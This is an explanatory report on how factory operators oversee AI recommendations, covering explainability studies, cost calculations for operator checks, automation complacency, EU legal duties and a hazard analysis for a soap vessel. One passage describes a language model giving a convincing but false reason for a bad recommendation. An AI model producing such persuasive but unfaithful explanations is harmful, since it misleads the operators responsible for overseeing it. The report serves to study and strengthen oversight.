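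This study consisted of a pilot interview and four main interviews. Two of the interviewees had been operators, but none still was. They said that operators at one plant, who each ran several lines, would probably ask for explanations only when something went wrong, while those at the other plant would ask more often.

In the pilot interview, the company's director of smart factory expected operators to ask for fewer explanations as the system became more autonomous. They may, but that would be bad for oversight. An operator who didn't choose a setting knows less about why it changed, so needs an explanation more when the product starts to look wrong.

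For *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions*, Heider, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) at the University of Augsburg surveyed all 11 members of a production planning team at a large manufacturer. The team was due to get software that would rearrange production when a delivery failed to arrive and draw up the daily order of jobs. Six planners would not trust a rearranged schedule without additional information, and eight would not trust a daily one. For rearranged schedules, none would trust the software just because it had done well in the past.

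The planners mostly wanted short explanations. Nine thought information about how the software had searched for a schedule should fit in a tooltip (a small pop-up box). Eight wanted tables, while only two wanted graphs. Eight also wanted to know why a schedule that broke one of the planning rules might still be worth choosing.

The company's databases were incomplete, so the software sometimes had to rely on assumptions that might be false. Showing planners these assumptions could help them catch errors. If they can see that a schedule depends on the bottle caps arriving on Thursday, a planner who has just heard that the lorry broke down can reject the schedule immediately.

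In both studies, people said what they wanted from explanations, but neither study tested whether getting it would help them catch more errors. An explanation can be short, clear and easy to understand and still be wrong, as when a red box marks the wrong place.

In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) tested only three operators, who worked on an automotive press line. They responded to four machine faults on a simulated control panel. One version of the panel showed warnings and error codes. The other also showed causes, an indication of the system's confidence, and recommended actions. Apak reports that the operators worked harder to make sense of the first version and that their trust was steadier with the second.

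The paper gives no scores for trust, workload, speed or accuracy. The operators saw the same four faults with both versions, so they may have remembered some answers. The second version also included recommended actions, so any benefit may have come from those rather than from the explanations. The study is a reasonable pilot, but it is very weak evidence that explanations improve oversight.

*Do Users Exploit XAI-saliency Maps in AI-supported Decision Making?* (Haslgrübler, 2025) is another small recent study. It used eye tracking to study ten people making 20 decisions, some with heatmaps and some without. With only ten participants, it could reliably detect only a very large effect.

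### Reasons written by language models

A language model could easily turn a rule or a heatmap into the two or three sentences that the REHAU interviewees recommended. There seems to be no published experiment on whether such text helps factory workers catch errors, but one could follow the design of a pension experiment, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026). Participants chose a portfolio, saw a language model's recommendation, and could then revise their choice. Some saw only the recommended numbers, while others also read the model's reasons, so the researchers could separate the effect of the reasons from that of the advice. The advice also came in a cautious version and a riskier one.

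A factory could show operators 40 recommended settings, ten of them wrong, and give written reasons to half of the operators. If the operators given reasons accepted more of the right settings and fewer of the wrong ones than the other half did, the reasons would be helping them tell the two apart. If they accepted more of both, the reasons would only be making the advice more persuasive.

Persuasion is a serious risk because a language model can write a convincing reason for a bad recommendation, and that reason may have nothing to do with how the software arrived at it. Suppose nozzle 7 on the soap line is clogged, and the software recommends a longer valve time because the average weight is low. A language model then explains that the soap is colder than usual. The operator checks the thermometer, sees that the soap is cold, and accepts the change without discovering the clog.

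### What an operator can check

A useful explanation for that recommendation would be "The average weight across all twelve nozzles is 1 gram below target." The operator can test this with a bench scale, and the word "average" is a reason to weigh a bottle from each nozzle. "Confidence: 94%" would be much less useful, because the operator could not check it at the machine.

The operator also needs something to compare the explanation with. At Siemens this was the photograph of a faultless board, which even people with no experience could use. Checking other explanations requires experience. If the software attributes a capper's noise to a worn bearing, an operator who has heard worn bearings before can judge whether this sounds like one, but a new operator may have to accept the explanation without checking it.

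The operator's evidence should come from a different source than the software's. If both rely on the same faulty thermometer, their agreement doesn't show that the temperature reading is right. An operator who notices that the soap is pouring more slowly than it should at that temperature has independent evidence about the reading.

Checking also has to be quick compared with redoing the whole task. Participants in the chocolate experiments could easily inspect one marked bar but had little time to search the other 80, which may explain why they searched those less thoroughly. Telling people to be more careful would probably not help much if they still had only five seconds.

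Finally, the explanation has to come from the same calculation as the recommendation, or checking it will reveal little about whether the recommendation is right. Even a heatmap that does come from that calculation can highlight the wrong area, so an operator who finds nothing wrong there should inspect the rest of the product before approving it.

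## How much does an operator's check add, and when does it fail?

Inspecting the rest of a product takes time, and an operator who checks recommendations will sometimes reject good ones. Suppose the soap line's software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. An operator who catches 80% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the right ones will stop 40 errors, miss 10, and lose 95 good recommendations. The check is worthwhile only if catching an error is worth more than about 2.4 times as much as keeping a good recommendation (95 ÷ 40).

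### A better AI can make the same check worse

To calculate this break-even ratio for other systems, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the operator catches, and *f* the share of right ones that the operator rejects:

break-even ratio = *f* × (1 − *e*) ÷ (*c* × *e*)

The table keeps the operator exactly as good as before (*c* = 80%, *f* = 10%) and changes only the AI.

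| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors caught | Errors passed | Good recommendations lost | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 99 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 99.9 | 125 |

Suppose accepting a wrong setting wastes 60 bottles of soap and rejecting a right one wastes 10. If 50 recommendations are wrong, the operator's check saves 2,400 bottles and wastes 950. If only 10 are wrong, it saves 480 and wastes 990, so the factory would waste less soap by accepting every recommendation.

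The operator can restore the value of the check by rejecting fewer good recommendations. If *f* fell from 10% to 1%, the ratio for 10 wrong recommendations would drop from 12.4 to 1.2. At the override rates of the Siemens workers who saw heatmaps, the ratio for 50 wrong recommendations would be about 0.3.

The calculation leaves out the operator's time and treats all errors as equally bad. If the one wrong recommendation in the last row would wreck the filler, catching it could easily be worth more than 125 small adjustments. But a factory can't assume that a human check makes a system safer. Gaube and colleagues say that oversight should reduce the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI.

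### A false alarm about an empty tank

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) makes a similar calculation for a cheese factory in Israel with 30 milk containers. When a container runs empty, a sensor triggers an alert in the control room, and the operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent.

About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports that a container is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator believes the alert, detergent ruins the milk. About five minutes later, green milk products come out on the production line and the workers there raise the alarm.

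Each container empties 4.8 times a day on average. Over a working month of 27 days, the 30 containers produce about 3,900 true alerts and one false one. An operator who doubts an alert can walk to the container, climb a ladder and look inside. The check takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the container is empty. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average.

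The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90% of the time, so they would wrongly doubt 10% of the true alerts. If they checked whenever they had doubts, they would make about 390 needless trips a month at a cost of over 290,000 shekels, and would save about 4,500 shekels' worth of milk and detergent. Even when an operator thinks an alert is false, there is a 99.8% chance that it is true. Douer and colleagues conclude that the operator should always comply.

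### What a responsibility of zero means

The researchers then calculated how much responsibility the operator had for the outcome. They used the Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model, which comes from Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. For an alert system of this kind, the formula is:

responsibility = *H*(*X*|*Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*)

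*X* is the operator's action and *Y* is the system's output. *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible action. A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of 1 bit, and a completely predictable action has 0. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains about the action once you know the system's output.

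Suppose the soap line's software recommends lengthening the valve time in half of cases and leaving it alone in the other half, and the operator follows 90% of each kind of recommendation. If you don't know the recommendation, both actions are equally likely, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. Once you know it, you can predict the action 90% of the time, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits. The operator's responsibility is therefore 47%. It would be 8% for an operator who followed 99% of recommendations, and zero for one who followed them all, which is the best policy at the dairy.

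Douer and Meyer first applied the model to a simplified weapon system in which a person and a machine each try to tell targets from other objects. They measured ability as the gap between the average readings for targets and for other objects, relative to the random spread in the readings. When the machine's ability was more than double the person's, the person's responsibility fell below 20%. They argue that demands to keep a human in the loop can therefore mislead, because someone can make the final decision and still hardly affect the outcome.

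An exception arose when the person and the machine's designers valued outcomes very differently. A rational person then relied less on the machine, even one with three times their ability, and their responsibility rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. Similarly, an operator who has to clean up after every overflow may sensibly reject advice from software its designers tuned for output.

ResQu does not measure whether the operator's overrides are right. An operator who rejected one recommendation in ten at random would also score 47%. ResQu describes an average over many decisions, so it cannot show who was at fault in a particular case, and it doesn't cover legal or moral duties. It assumes that the system's behaviour stays stable. The weapon and dairy calculations also assume that people act rationally and know how good the system is.

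The dairy's zero also assumes that the operator's memory is 90% reliable in every case. A container holds enough milk for about four hours, so an operator who filled it 30 minutes ago has far better evidence than usual that an "empty" alert is false. At the paper's costs, walking over to look is worthwhile once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13%, which it could well do here.

Douer and colleagues described almost exactly this situation to five employees. In their first scenario, the shift supervisor had filled a container half an hour earlier but was out of the room when the alert arrived. The operator complied with it, and the factory lost 10,000 shekels. Among the five employees, a control-room operator thought the operator in the scenario had little responsibility. A shift supervisor, a quality manager and a finance chief held the operator fully responsible, partly because the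 operator could have consulted the supervisor, and a production worker largely agreed.

In another scenario, the operator doubted an alert, checked it, and found it was correct. Three of the five still held the operator responsible for the delay, which cost 750 shekels. These are the views of five people in one factory, and the researchers call them anecdotal. But an operator who expects blame for a needless check as well as for a missed error has little reason to think hard about which is more likely.

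### The hardest tasks and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) set out the classic argument against relying on operators to catch a machine's mistakes. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators mostly watch, so they get less practice. But when something goes wrong and the process needs unusual actions, they have to take over, which requires more skill than average.

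Physical skills fade without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people build it by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The most successful automation might then need the most operator training, since it gives people the fewest chances to learn on the job.

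An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, as longer valve times would have done with the clogged nozzle.

Bainbridge also thought that checking a computer that makes better decisions than the operator does was "an impossible task", because the operator could not follow the calculations in real time and could only judge whether the results seemed acceptable. Her argument is less convincing when the operator has evidence that the computer lacks, such as the bench-scale weights that revealed the clogged nozzle.

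Few studies have measured skill loss in factories that use AI. In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) drew on two years of workshops and interviews with technology providers and with manufacturers in the automotive, aerospace and coatings industries. They describe the loss of human potential as a major concern for industry and warn that workers could gradually become unable to question the AI's decisions, but theirs is a position paper and they did not test anyone's skills. To show a loss, a factory would have to test operators before introducing the AI and again, without its help, a year or two later.

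### When errors are rare and alarms are not

Operators may stop paying attention long before they lose their skill. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could watch a display for no more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Bainbridge also expected operators to stop monitoring a system effectively once it had worked well for a long time. Making them write down readings would not solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

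People also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) examines this effect in people who sort images of white blood cells. According to the paper, adding reviewers may not help much, because the same conditions can lead them all to make the same mistakes. Three inspectors who each miss 30% of defects would together miss only 2.7% if their errors were independent, but still 30% if they all missed the same defects.

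The operator in the worked example would probably also catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improved. If the AI went from 50 errors to 10 and this lowered the operator's catch rate from 80% to 50%, the break-even ratio would rise to about 20 instead of 12.4. The 80% used in the table is therefore probably too high for the lower rows. How far catch rates fall in factories is unknown, since the blood-cell study did not involve factory work.

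*Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) describes a system in which software flags images of silicon sensors that seem to show damage, and an inspector confirms or corrects its choices. The developers also show inspectors 10% of the images the software classified as normal, because they expected that inspectors who saw only suspicious images would tend to confirm every flag. The extra images also give inspectors a chance to find damage the software missed.

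The strongest industrial evidence on false alarms comes from circuit-board factories, where a camera system measures each solder joint and sends suspicious boards to an operator for a second look. In the production records that Pfab and Rothering (2025) analysed in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, about 99% of the flagged joints had no defect. Siemens, where both worked, puts the share of false alarms at up to 95% on a page about using AI to reduce them. On the same page, the company says operators have a 30% chance of missing a real error in manual inspection, and attributes some mistakes to fatigue from the false alarms.

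On these figures, for every 1,000 flagged joints, the operator would check 990 good ones, catch seven of the ten defects and miss three. This is only a rough estimate, because the 30% miss rate is a vendor's figure and may not apply to the same factory.

An AI filter between the camera and the operator can remove some false alarms. Pfab and Rothering set a target of removing at least 40% of them while losing no more than 1% of real defects. A filter that just met this target would still send the operator 594 good joints for about every ten bad ones, so over 98% of the alarms the operator saw would be false. Nobody would recheck the boards the filter cleared, so the operator could not catch its mistakes on them. The data also changed over time, with some kinds of joint appearing only in certain periods, so a filter that passed its first test could get worse later.

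In a case study of its own plant in Rastatt, Siemens reports that its filter is consistently more accurate than the operator. If so, the operator would add little by rechecking the same measurements, but might add more by looking at the board itself, since the filter works from measurements.

### Too little time, information or authority

The closest evidence on time pressure comes from *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), in which 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, handled three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. All of them had alarms and on-screen procedures, but only some also had an AI system that detected the fault, explained its likely consequences and listed the steps to take.

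In the two simpler faults, people with the AI recovered faster and performed better overall. In the third, which required keeping a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while alarms flooded the screen, people with the AI acknowledged more alarms but did not do significantly better on any other measure. Filtering out less important alarms, a much simpler aid, reduced the error rate in that scenario.

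The experiment had only about 21 people in each of its two groups, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested whether advice helped people deal with a fault, which is only indirect evidence about whether they would notice bad advice. But someone too busy to benefit from good advice probably has little time to check it. Bainbridge noted that operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond to a sudden recommendation has no time for this.

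Even with enough time, people may check the wrong things. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to find errors in AI agents' work on multi-step computer tasks. Participants missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned screen, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. The study did not involve factory work, but a manager who asks operators whether a new screen helps could likewise mistake their confidence for accuracy.

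Lack of independent information is a clearer problem in industry. An operator in the dairy's control room could check the alert only against their own memory of filling the container. The operators at the Indian steelworks, who rejected the faulty heating recommendations, could measure each batch's temperature. Neither case is an experiment, but the difference fits Douer and Meyer's argument that people contribute most when they have information sources the machine lacks.

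*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) points out that operators also need the power to act on what they notice. Douer and Meyer describe a "double bind" in which an organisation holds someone responsible for a process without giving them the authority to control it. Both arguments are conceptual, and no factory study seems to have counted how often operators spot a bad recommendation but can't stop it.

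In the worked example, if the operator needs a supervisor's permission to reject a recommendation and gets it for only 20 of the 40 errors they notice, 30 errors get through instead of 10. These would appear in the log as 30 wrong recommendations that the operator accepted. A manager might then send the operator for more training, when the better remedy would be to let them stop the filler.

### Looking too dependent on the AI

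Operators may also reject good advice because of how it would look to accept it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) tested this with 450 American freelancers who labelled images online. Each sorted 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and bottles. After choosing, they saw an AI's answer and could switch to it if it differed from their own. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, and none was as accurate without it.

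A personnel specialist then rated the workers, and the ratings helped decide who would get more work at double the pay. For one group, the specialist saw only each worker's accuracy, while for the others the specialist also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. Workers knew which information the specialist would see. They also knew that the ratings should reflect only how accurately they would do the same job again.

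Workers switched to the AI's answer for 30.5% of photographs when their switching was private and 26.2% when the specialist could see it, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Under observation, they spent about two seconds longer on their first choice, but it was no more accurate. They also became no better at telling when the AI was wrong. Almog simulated randomly rejecting 14% of the AI answers that the private group had accepted, and accuracy fell by almost the same amount.

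For the operator in the worked example, a similar change would do far more harm than good. The operator originally accepts 855 correct recommendations and 10 wrong ones. Rejecting another 14% of these at random would lose about 120 more correct recommendations and catch only one or two more wrong ones.

The workers seem to have worried most that relying on the AI would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgement. Telling them that the specialist already knew about their good track record made no difference. The worry was also realistic, because when Almog later asked some of them to rate other workers, they marked people down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer, even though their pay depended on picking accurate people.

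The effect could be stronger or weaker among factory operators than among freelancers. Operators have known their managers for years, and many take pride in not needing instructions, which might make them more reluctant to seem dependent. But praise for following recommendations, as at the Indian steelworks, could make them less reluctant. In either case, recording each operator's overrides can change the behaviour the record is supposed to measure.

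### Errors that no log records

The calculations so far count only what operators do with recommendations, which leaves out much of what they contribute. When the soap-line operator set aside a box of ragged caps, the capper probably jammed less often that morning, but the log doesn't record prevented jams. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more generally that designers often treat variation in how people work as a risk to control, even though few of their own solutions would work without it.

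This is a good argument against removing operators on the grounds that their overrides lose more than they save. It is a weaker argument for making them approve every recommendation, because the operator could have set aside the caps even if the software had been adjusting the valves by itself. A factory therefore needs to measure the value of the approval step separately from that of having an experienced person at the line.

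A factory could measure what the approval step adds by comparing similar runs with and without it. *FlakeForge* (2026) reports a small laboratory example, in which software finds tiny crystal flakes in microscope images and designs electronic devices around them. On one chip, the software working alone placed 27 devices, of which 13 needed no correction. When a person reviewed its work at two points during the run, it placed 34 devices, of which 24 needed no correction. The reviewer could also drop a good flake to leave room for a better one nearby, which would not show up in a count of caught errors.

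On the soap line, the factory could randomly choose shifts in which the software makes small valve changes without approval, within the engineer's limits, while the operator runs the line as usual. In the other shifts, the operator would have to approve each change. If waste and stoppages were about the same after a few months, the approvals would be adding little. The factory could only test changes that could do no serious harm, so the result would not show how much approvals help with more dangerous changes.

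The factory could estimate the operators' other contributions partly from data it already has. Amazu and colleagues point out that process plants log manual interventions but rarely analyse them. Oppermann and colleagues suggest marking users' corrections on a timeline alongside the anomalies the system detects. An engineer could then see, for instance, that one operator often slows the conveyor shortly before the capper's vibration rises, and ask the operator what they had noticed.

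Independent checks can show how often operators are right. In the circuit-board factory described in *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023), a camera system flags joints and an operator labels each flagged joint good or bad. A second person who examines a "bad" joint under a microscope may find that it has no defect. To count the defects that operators miss, a factory would also need to examine a random sample of the joints they labeled good.

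These records would not include an action such as setting aside the caps. For a sample of shifts, an observer could write down each action the operator took without a prompt from the software, and ask why. The factory could then test some of the operator's reasons, for example by running 200 of the rejected caps through the machine at the end of a shift and counting the jams.

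## What do law and safety engineering require of oversight in a factory?

The law mostly lets factories decide how closely operators check software that affects only caps and bottle weights. A ragged cap can jam a capper but is unlikely to hurt anyone. The law is stricter when a wrong output could injure someone. In the European Union, the main laws are the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the Machinery Regulation, which sets safety requirements for machines. Amendments known as the digital omnibus changed both in July 2026. Long before either law, safety engineers had a stricter principle that protection against serious harm must not depend on an operator noticing bad advice.

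### When advice counts as high-risk

Most of the AI Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems. When factory AI is high-risk, it is usually because it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the omnibus, defines a safety component as one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or that would endanger them if it failed. Software used only for non-safety aspects of performance, convenience or quality control is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

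Much advice on speed or quality therefore falls outside the class. If the soap line's software recommends the wrong valve time, the bottles come out underfilled or overfilled. If the inspection camera misses a crooked label, a customer may complain. By contrast, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy) gives collision detection in machinery and gas monitoring in explosive environments as examples of safety components.

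The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat detecting wear as a safety function if the worn part could hurt someone, so a maintenance warning about the capper's bearing probably would not count, but one about the brake on a hoist would. The draft also counts missed detections and gradual loss of accuracy as failures, but does not treat a purely financial loss as endangerment. It dates from May 2026, before the new definition became law, though both versions of the definition have the same two routes.

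A system can also be high-risk because of how an employer uses it. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* lists employment and critical infrastructure among the areas covered by the Act's Annex III. The employment category includes AI that evaluates workers' performance. A system that advises operators on speed could therefore become high-risk if it also scored each operator for managers, even if it put no one in physical danger.

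### What the maker and the employer have to do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The maker must build in the means of doing so or specify what the employer has to provide. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
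- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, which in a factory is normally the employer. The employer must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at work, the employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives, but this article does not require their consent.

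An employer who made operators ask a supervisor before rejecting each recommendation would have trouble showing that those operators had "authority". But neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output.

### The omnibus and its dates

Both articles were due to apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The omnibus then moved machinery to Section B of the Act's list of product laws (Annex I), where almost none of the Act applies directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from the Parliament and the Council. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, describes that regulation as now the main framework for AI that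 performs a safety function in a machine.

| Date | What changes for factories |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The omnibus enters into force and moves machinery to Section B |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation begins to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 apply to high-risk uses in Annex III, such as evaluating workers (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | They apply to high-risk AI in products that remain in Section A (originally August 2027), and the delegated acts for machinery must apply |

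Pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres remain in Section A, so two vessels in the same factory could come under different rules. Further delegated acts may limit Article 14 for Section A products whose own laws protect people equally well. High-risk systems of a type already on the market when the rules begin to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

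*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection for machinery as relocated rather than dropped. This is true of Article 14, because the delegated acts have to reflect it, along with duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Article 26 is not on that list, so the omnibus doesn't require anyone to recreate, for machinery, the employer's duties to give overseers authority and to inform workers.

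The Machinery Regulation mainly governs those who make and sell machines. Employers also have duties under an older law, the EU's 1989 directive on health and safety at work, which requires them to assess risks and to consult workers about how new technology will affect their safety. However, the directive does not specifically give operators the authority to override an AI system.

### The Machinery Regulation from January 2027

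The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive. Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026), a sourcing company's guide for importers, warns that there is no transition period. Machines already in use can stay in use. But a factory can take on the legal duties of a manufacturer if it modifies a machine in a way the manufacturer did not plan, and the change creates a new hazard that requires certain protective measures. Digital changes count too, so a factory should check whether these duties would apply before connecting AI to an old line.

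Several requirements will affect AI well before the delegated acts arrive. A manufacturer must remove hazards by design where possible, then add protective devices against those that remain, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. The manufacturer's risk assessment must set limits for the safety functions. Neither the machine's learning nor an operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. An outside body must assess safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour, although it is debatable whether this includes a model that stops learning before sale.

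These duties apply even though the technical standards are unfinished. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to assess risks anyway, using current technical knowledge. Until there are AI standards for machinery, the omnibus lets manufacturers rely on the standards developed for the AI Act.

### What a German works council can insist on

German law gives workers some say over low-risk systems too. Employees can elect a works council if their workplace has at least five permanent staff who are eligible to vote. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer has to inform the council in good time about plans to use AI in work processes, and discuss the effects on employees with it. If the council has to assess an AI system, the law treats an outside expert as necessary, and the employer pays the expert's fees.

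The council's strongest right is that an employer needs its agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts also apply this rule to technology that is merely capable of such monitoring. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides.

Suppose the soap line's software logs which operator rejected each recommendation. The council could allow the log to be used to find errors in the software, provided that managers never use it in appraisals. It could also require a new discussion whenever the software starts collecting another kind of data. Such an agreement might have prevented some of the trouble over the tracking cameras in the detergent factories.

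This right would not let the council reject software just because its advice was poor. In January 2024, the labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there. The council would have other rights if the software affected health and safety or fundamentally changed how people worked, but those rights might not include a veto.

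### Advice that nobody has to follow

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its Australian counterpart published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as the controller on the soap line. The guidance is mainly for critical infrastructure, but most of it would also suit an ordinary factory.

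Its four principles are to understand the risks of AI, to consider whether a particular use is justified, to set up governance and testing, and to build in oversight and fail-safes. It recommends that people stay involved in important decisions and that the plant be able to run without the AI. It also warns that operators may lose manual skills, and strongly advises against letting language models make safety decisions.

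The agencies would rather plants send data out of the control network than give an AI system standing access to it. On the soap line, the software would receive a copy of the bottle weights but could not change a valve time itself. This would protect the controller if someone hacked the software, though the operator could still type in a bad recommendation.

The guidance is not binding, and the United States seems to have no federal rule that specifically requires human oversight of factory AI. Whether or not they use AI, American employers still have general safety duties, such as guarding machines and analysing hazards in plants that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals.

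Even in the EU, no AI-specific rule requires an operator's approval, an override button or an explanation for an AI system that advises on valve times and is not high-risk. The employer must take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use it. The omnibus clarified that this does not mean guaranteeing any particular level of knowledge.

### A recommendation to raise a temperature

Suppose the soap factory makes its own soap by heating oils with potassium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, in a closed, steam-jacketed vessel. Operators normally keep the mixture at 80 degrees, but software recommends 90 to finish one batch sooner.

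The thermometer is crusted with dried soap and reads 12 degrees low, so when the screen shows 90, the mixture will be at 102. It could boil, foam and force hot caustic liquid out through the hatch. The operator checks the screen, sees a normal 80 degrees and accepts the recommendation, because the only evidence available is the same false reading the software used.

Engineers and operators should find this problem in a hazard analysis before anyone installs the software. They go through the vessel part by part, asking what would happen if the temperature were too high, the stirrer stopped or the steam valve stuck open. For each case, they write down possible causes, consequences and existing protections. A wrong recommendation is another possible cause of a high temperature. They then ask what would prevent an injury if the operator did nothing.

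The best answer would be to remove the hazard, for instance by heating the vessel with water that never exceeds 95 degrees. If another product needs steam, the factory could combine three other protections:

- **A limit on permitted settings.** The controller accepts no target above 85 degrees, whether it comes from the software or the operator. With this thermometer, the mixture would reach 97 degrees and probably not boil. If the thermometer read 20 degrees low, the mixture would reach 105, so the limit is not enough by itself.
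- **An independent interlock.** A separate thermometer and circuit shut off the steam at 95 degrees. Here they would do so when the screen showed only 83, and the difference would reveal the faulty thermometer. Nobody can raise this threshold from the HMI.
- **A relief pipe.** If the mixture boils anyway, the pipe carries it to a catch tank away from people.

The interlock also has to leave the vessel in a safe state. A spring closes the steam valve if the power or compressed air fails. The stirrer should keep running if it can, because unreacted oil and caustic could separate and react suddenly when someone restarts the stirrer. A stop button that only switched off the AI would not be enough, since the controller would keep heating towards the last target it had accepted.

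A rough calculation shows how much the independent protections matter. Suppose a dangerous target would reach the vessel once every two years. If an operator caught nine out of ten, there would still be an accident about every 20 years. With no help from the operator, an interlock that fails once in 100 demands would reduce this to once every 200 years. Adding a relief pipe with the same failure rate would reduce it to once every 20,000 years.

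These figures assume that the protections fail independently. Safety engineers commonly credit an operator's response with stopping at most nine out of ten dangerous events, and only if the operator has a clear warning from a separate source and enough time to act. In this example the operator has no separate source, so engineers should give the check no credit. Gaube and colleagues treat human oversight as one layer within wider risk management, because it cannot address every risk. The operator may still notice odd foam or a smell and prevent a problem, but the vessel's safety should not depend on it.

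The engineers also have to repeat the analysis when the software changes. If a new version produced dangerous targets five times a year instead of once every two years, the interlock alone would allow an accident every 20 years, even though it worked as well as before.

The vessel's design may also affect its legal classification. The Commission's draft gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The AI is a safety component if the appliance is designed so that the AI's failure could cause a fire or explosion or produce carbon monoxide, even though efficiency is not a safety function. Software that only plans heating times is not a safety component if the worst result of a failure is a cold room or a higher bill. By the same reasoning, the soap-vessel software might avoid the high-risk class if the independent protections reliably prevented its errors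 from endangering anyone. The draft doesn't discuss such a case, but this reading would give manufacturers another reason to install an interlock.

### Protection for workers, or someone to blame?

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift with AI-supported emergency braking. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise them, and the brake doesn't engage. The driver gets no explanation, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Ståhl and Romani, both trade union officials, argue that those who design, make and deploy the technology should be responsible, not workers. They also object to leaving the safeguards for machinery unsettled until 2028.

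Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the driver's position a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, argues that oversight requirements can also make flawed systems look acceptable, because people often cannot do the checking the rules require. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. The dairy workers in the previous section lend some support to Elish's concern about blame, since several held an operator responsible for complying with a false alert even though compliance was normally the best policy.

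However, a duty of oversight can give workers a legal argument against their employer. Article 26 requires the employer to provide training, authority and support for oversight. If an employer told an operator to keep accepting recommendations because the shift was behind, the operator could reply that the law required the employer to let them refuse. Without such a duty, a company could leave a dangerous system unsupervised, or assign its supervision to someone already running three lines.

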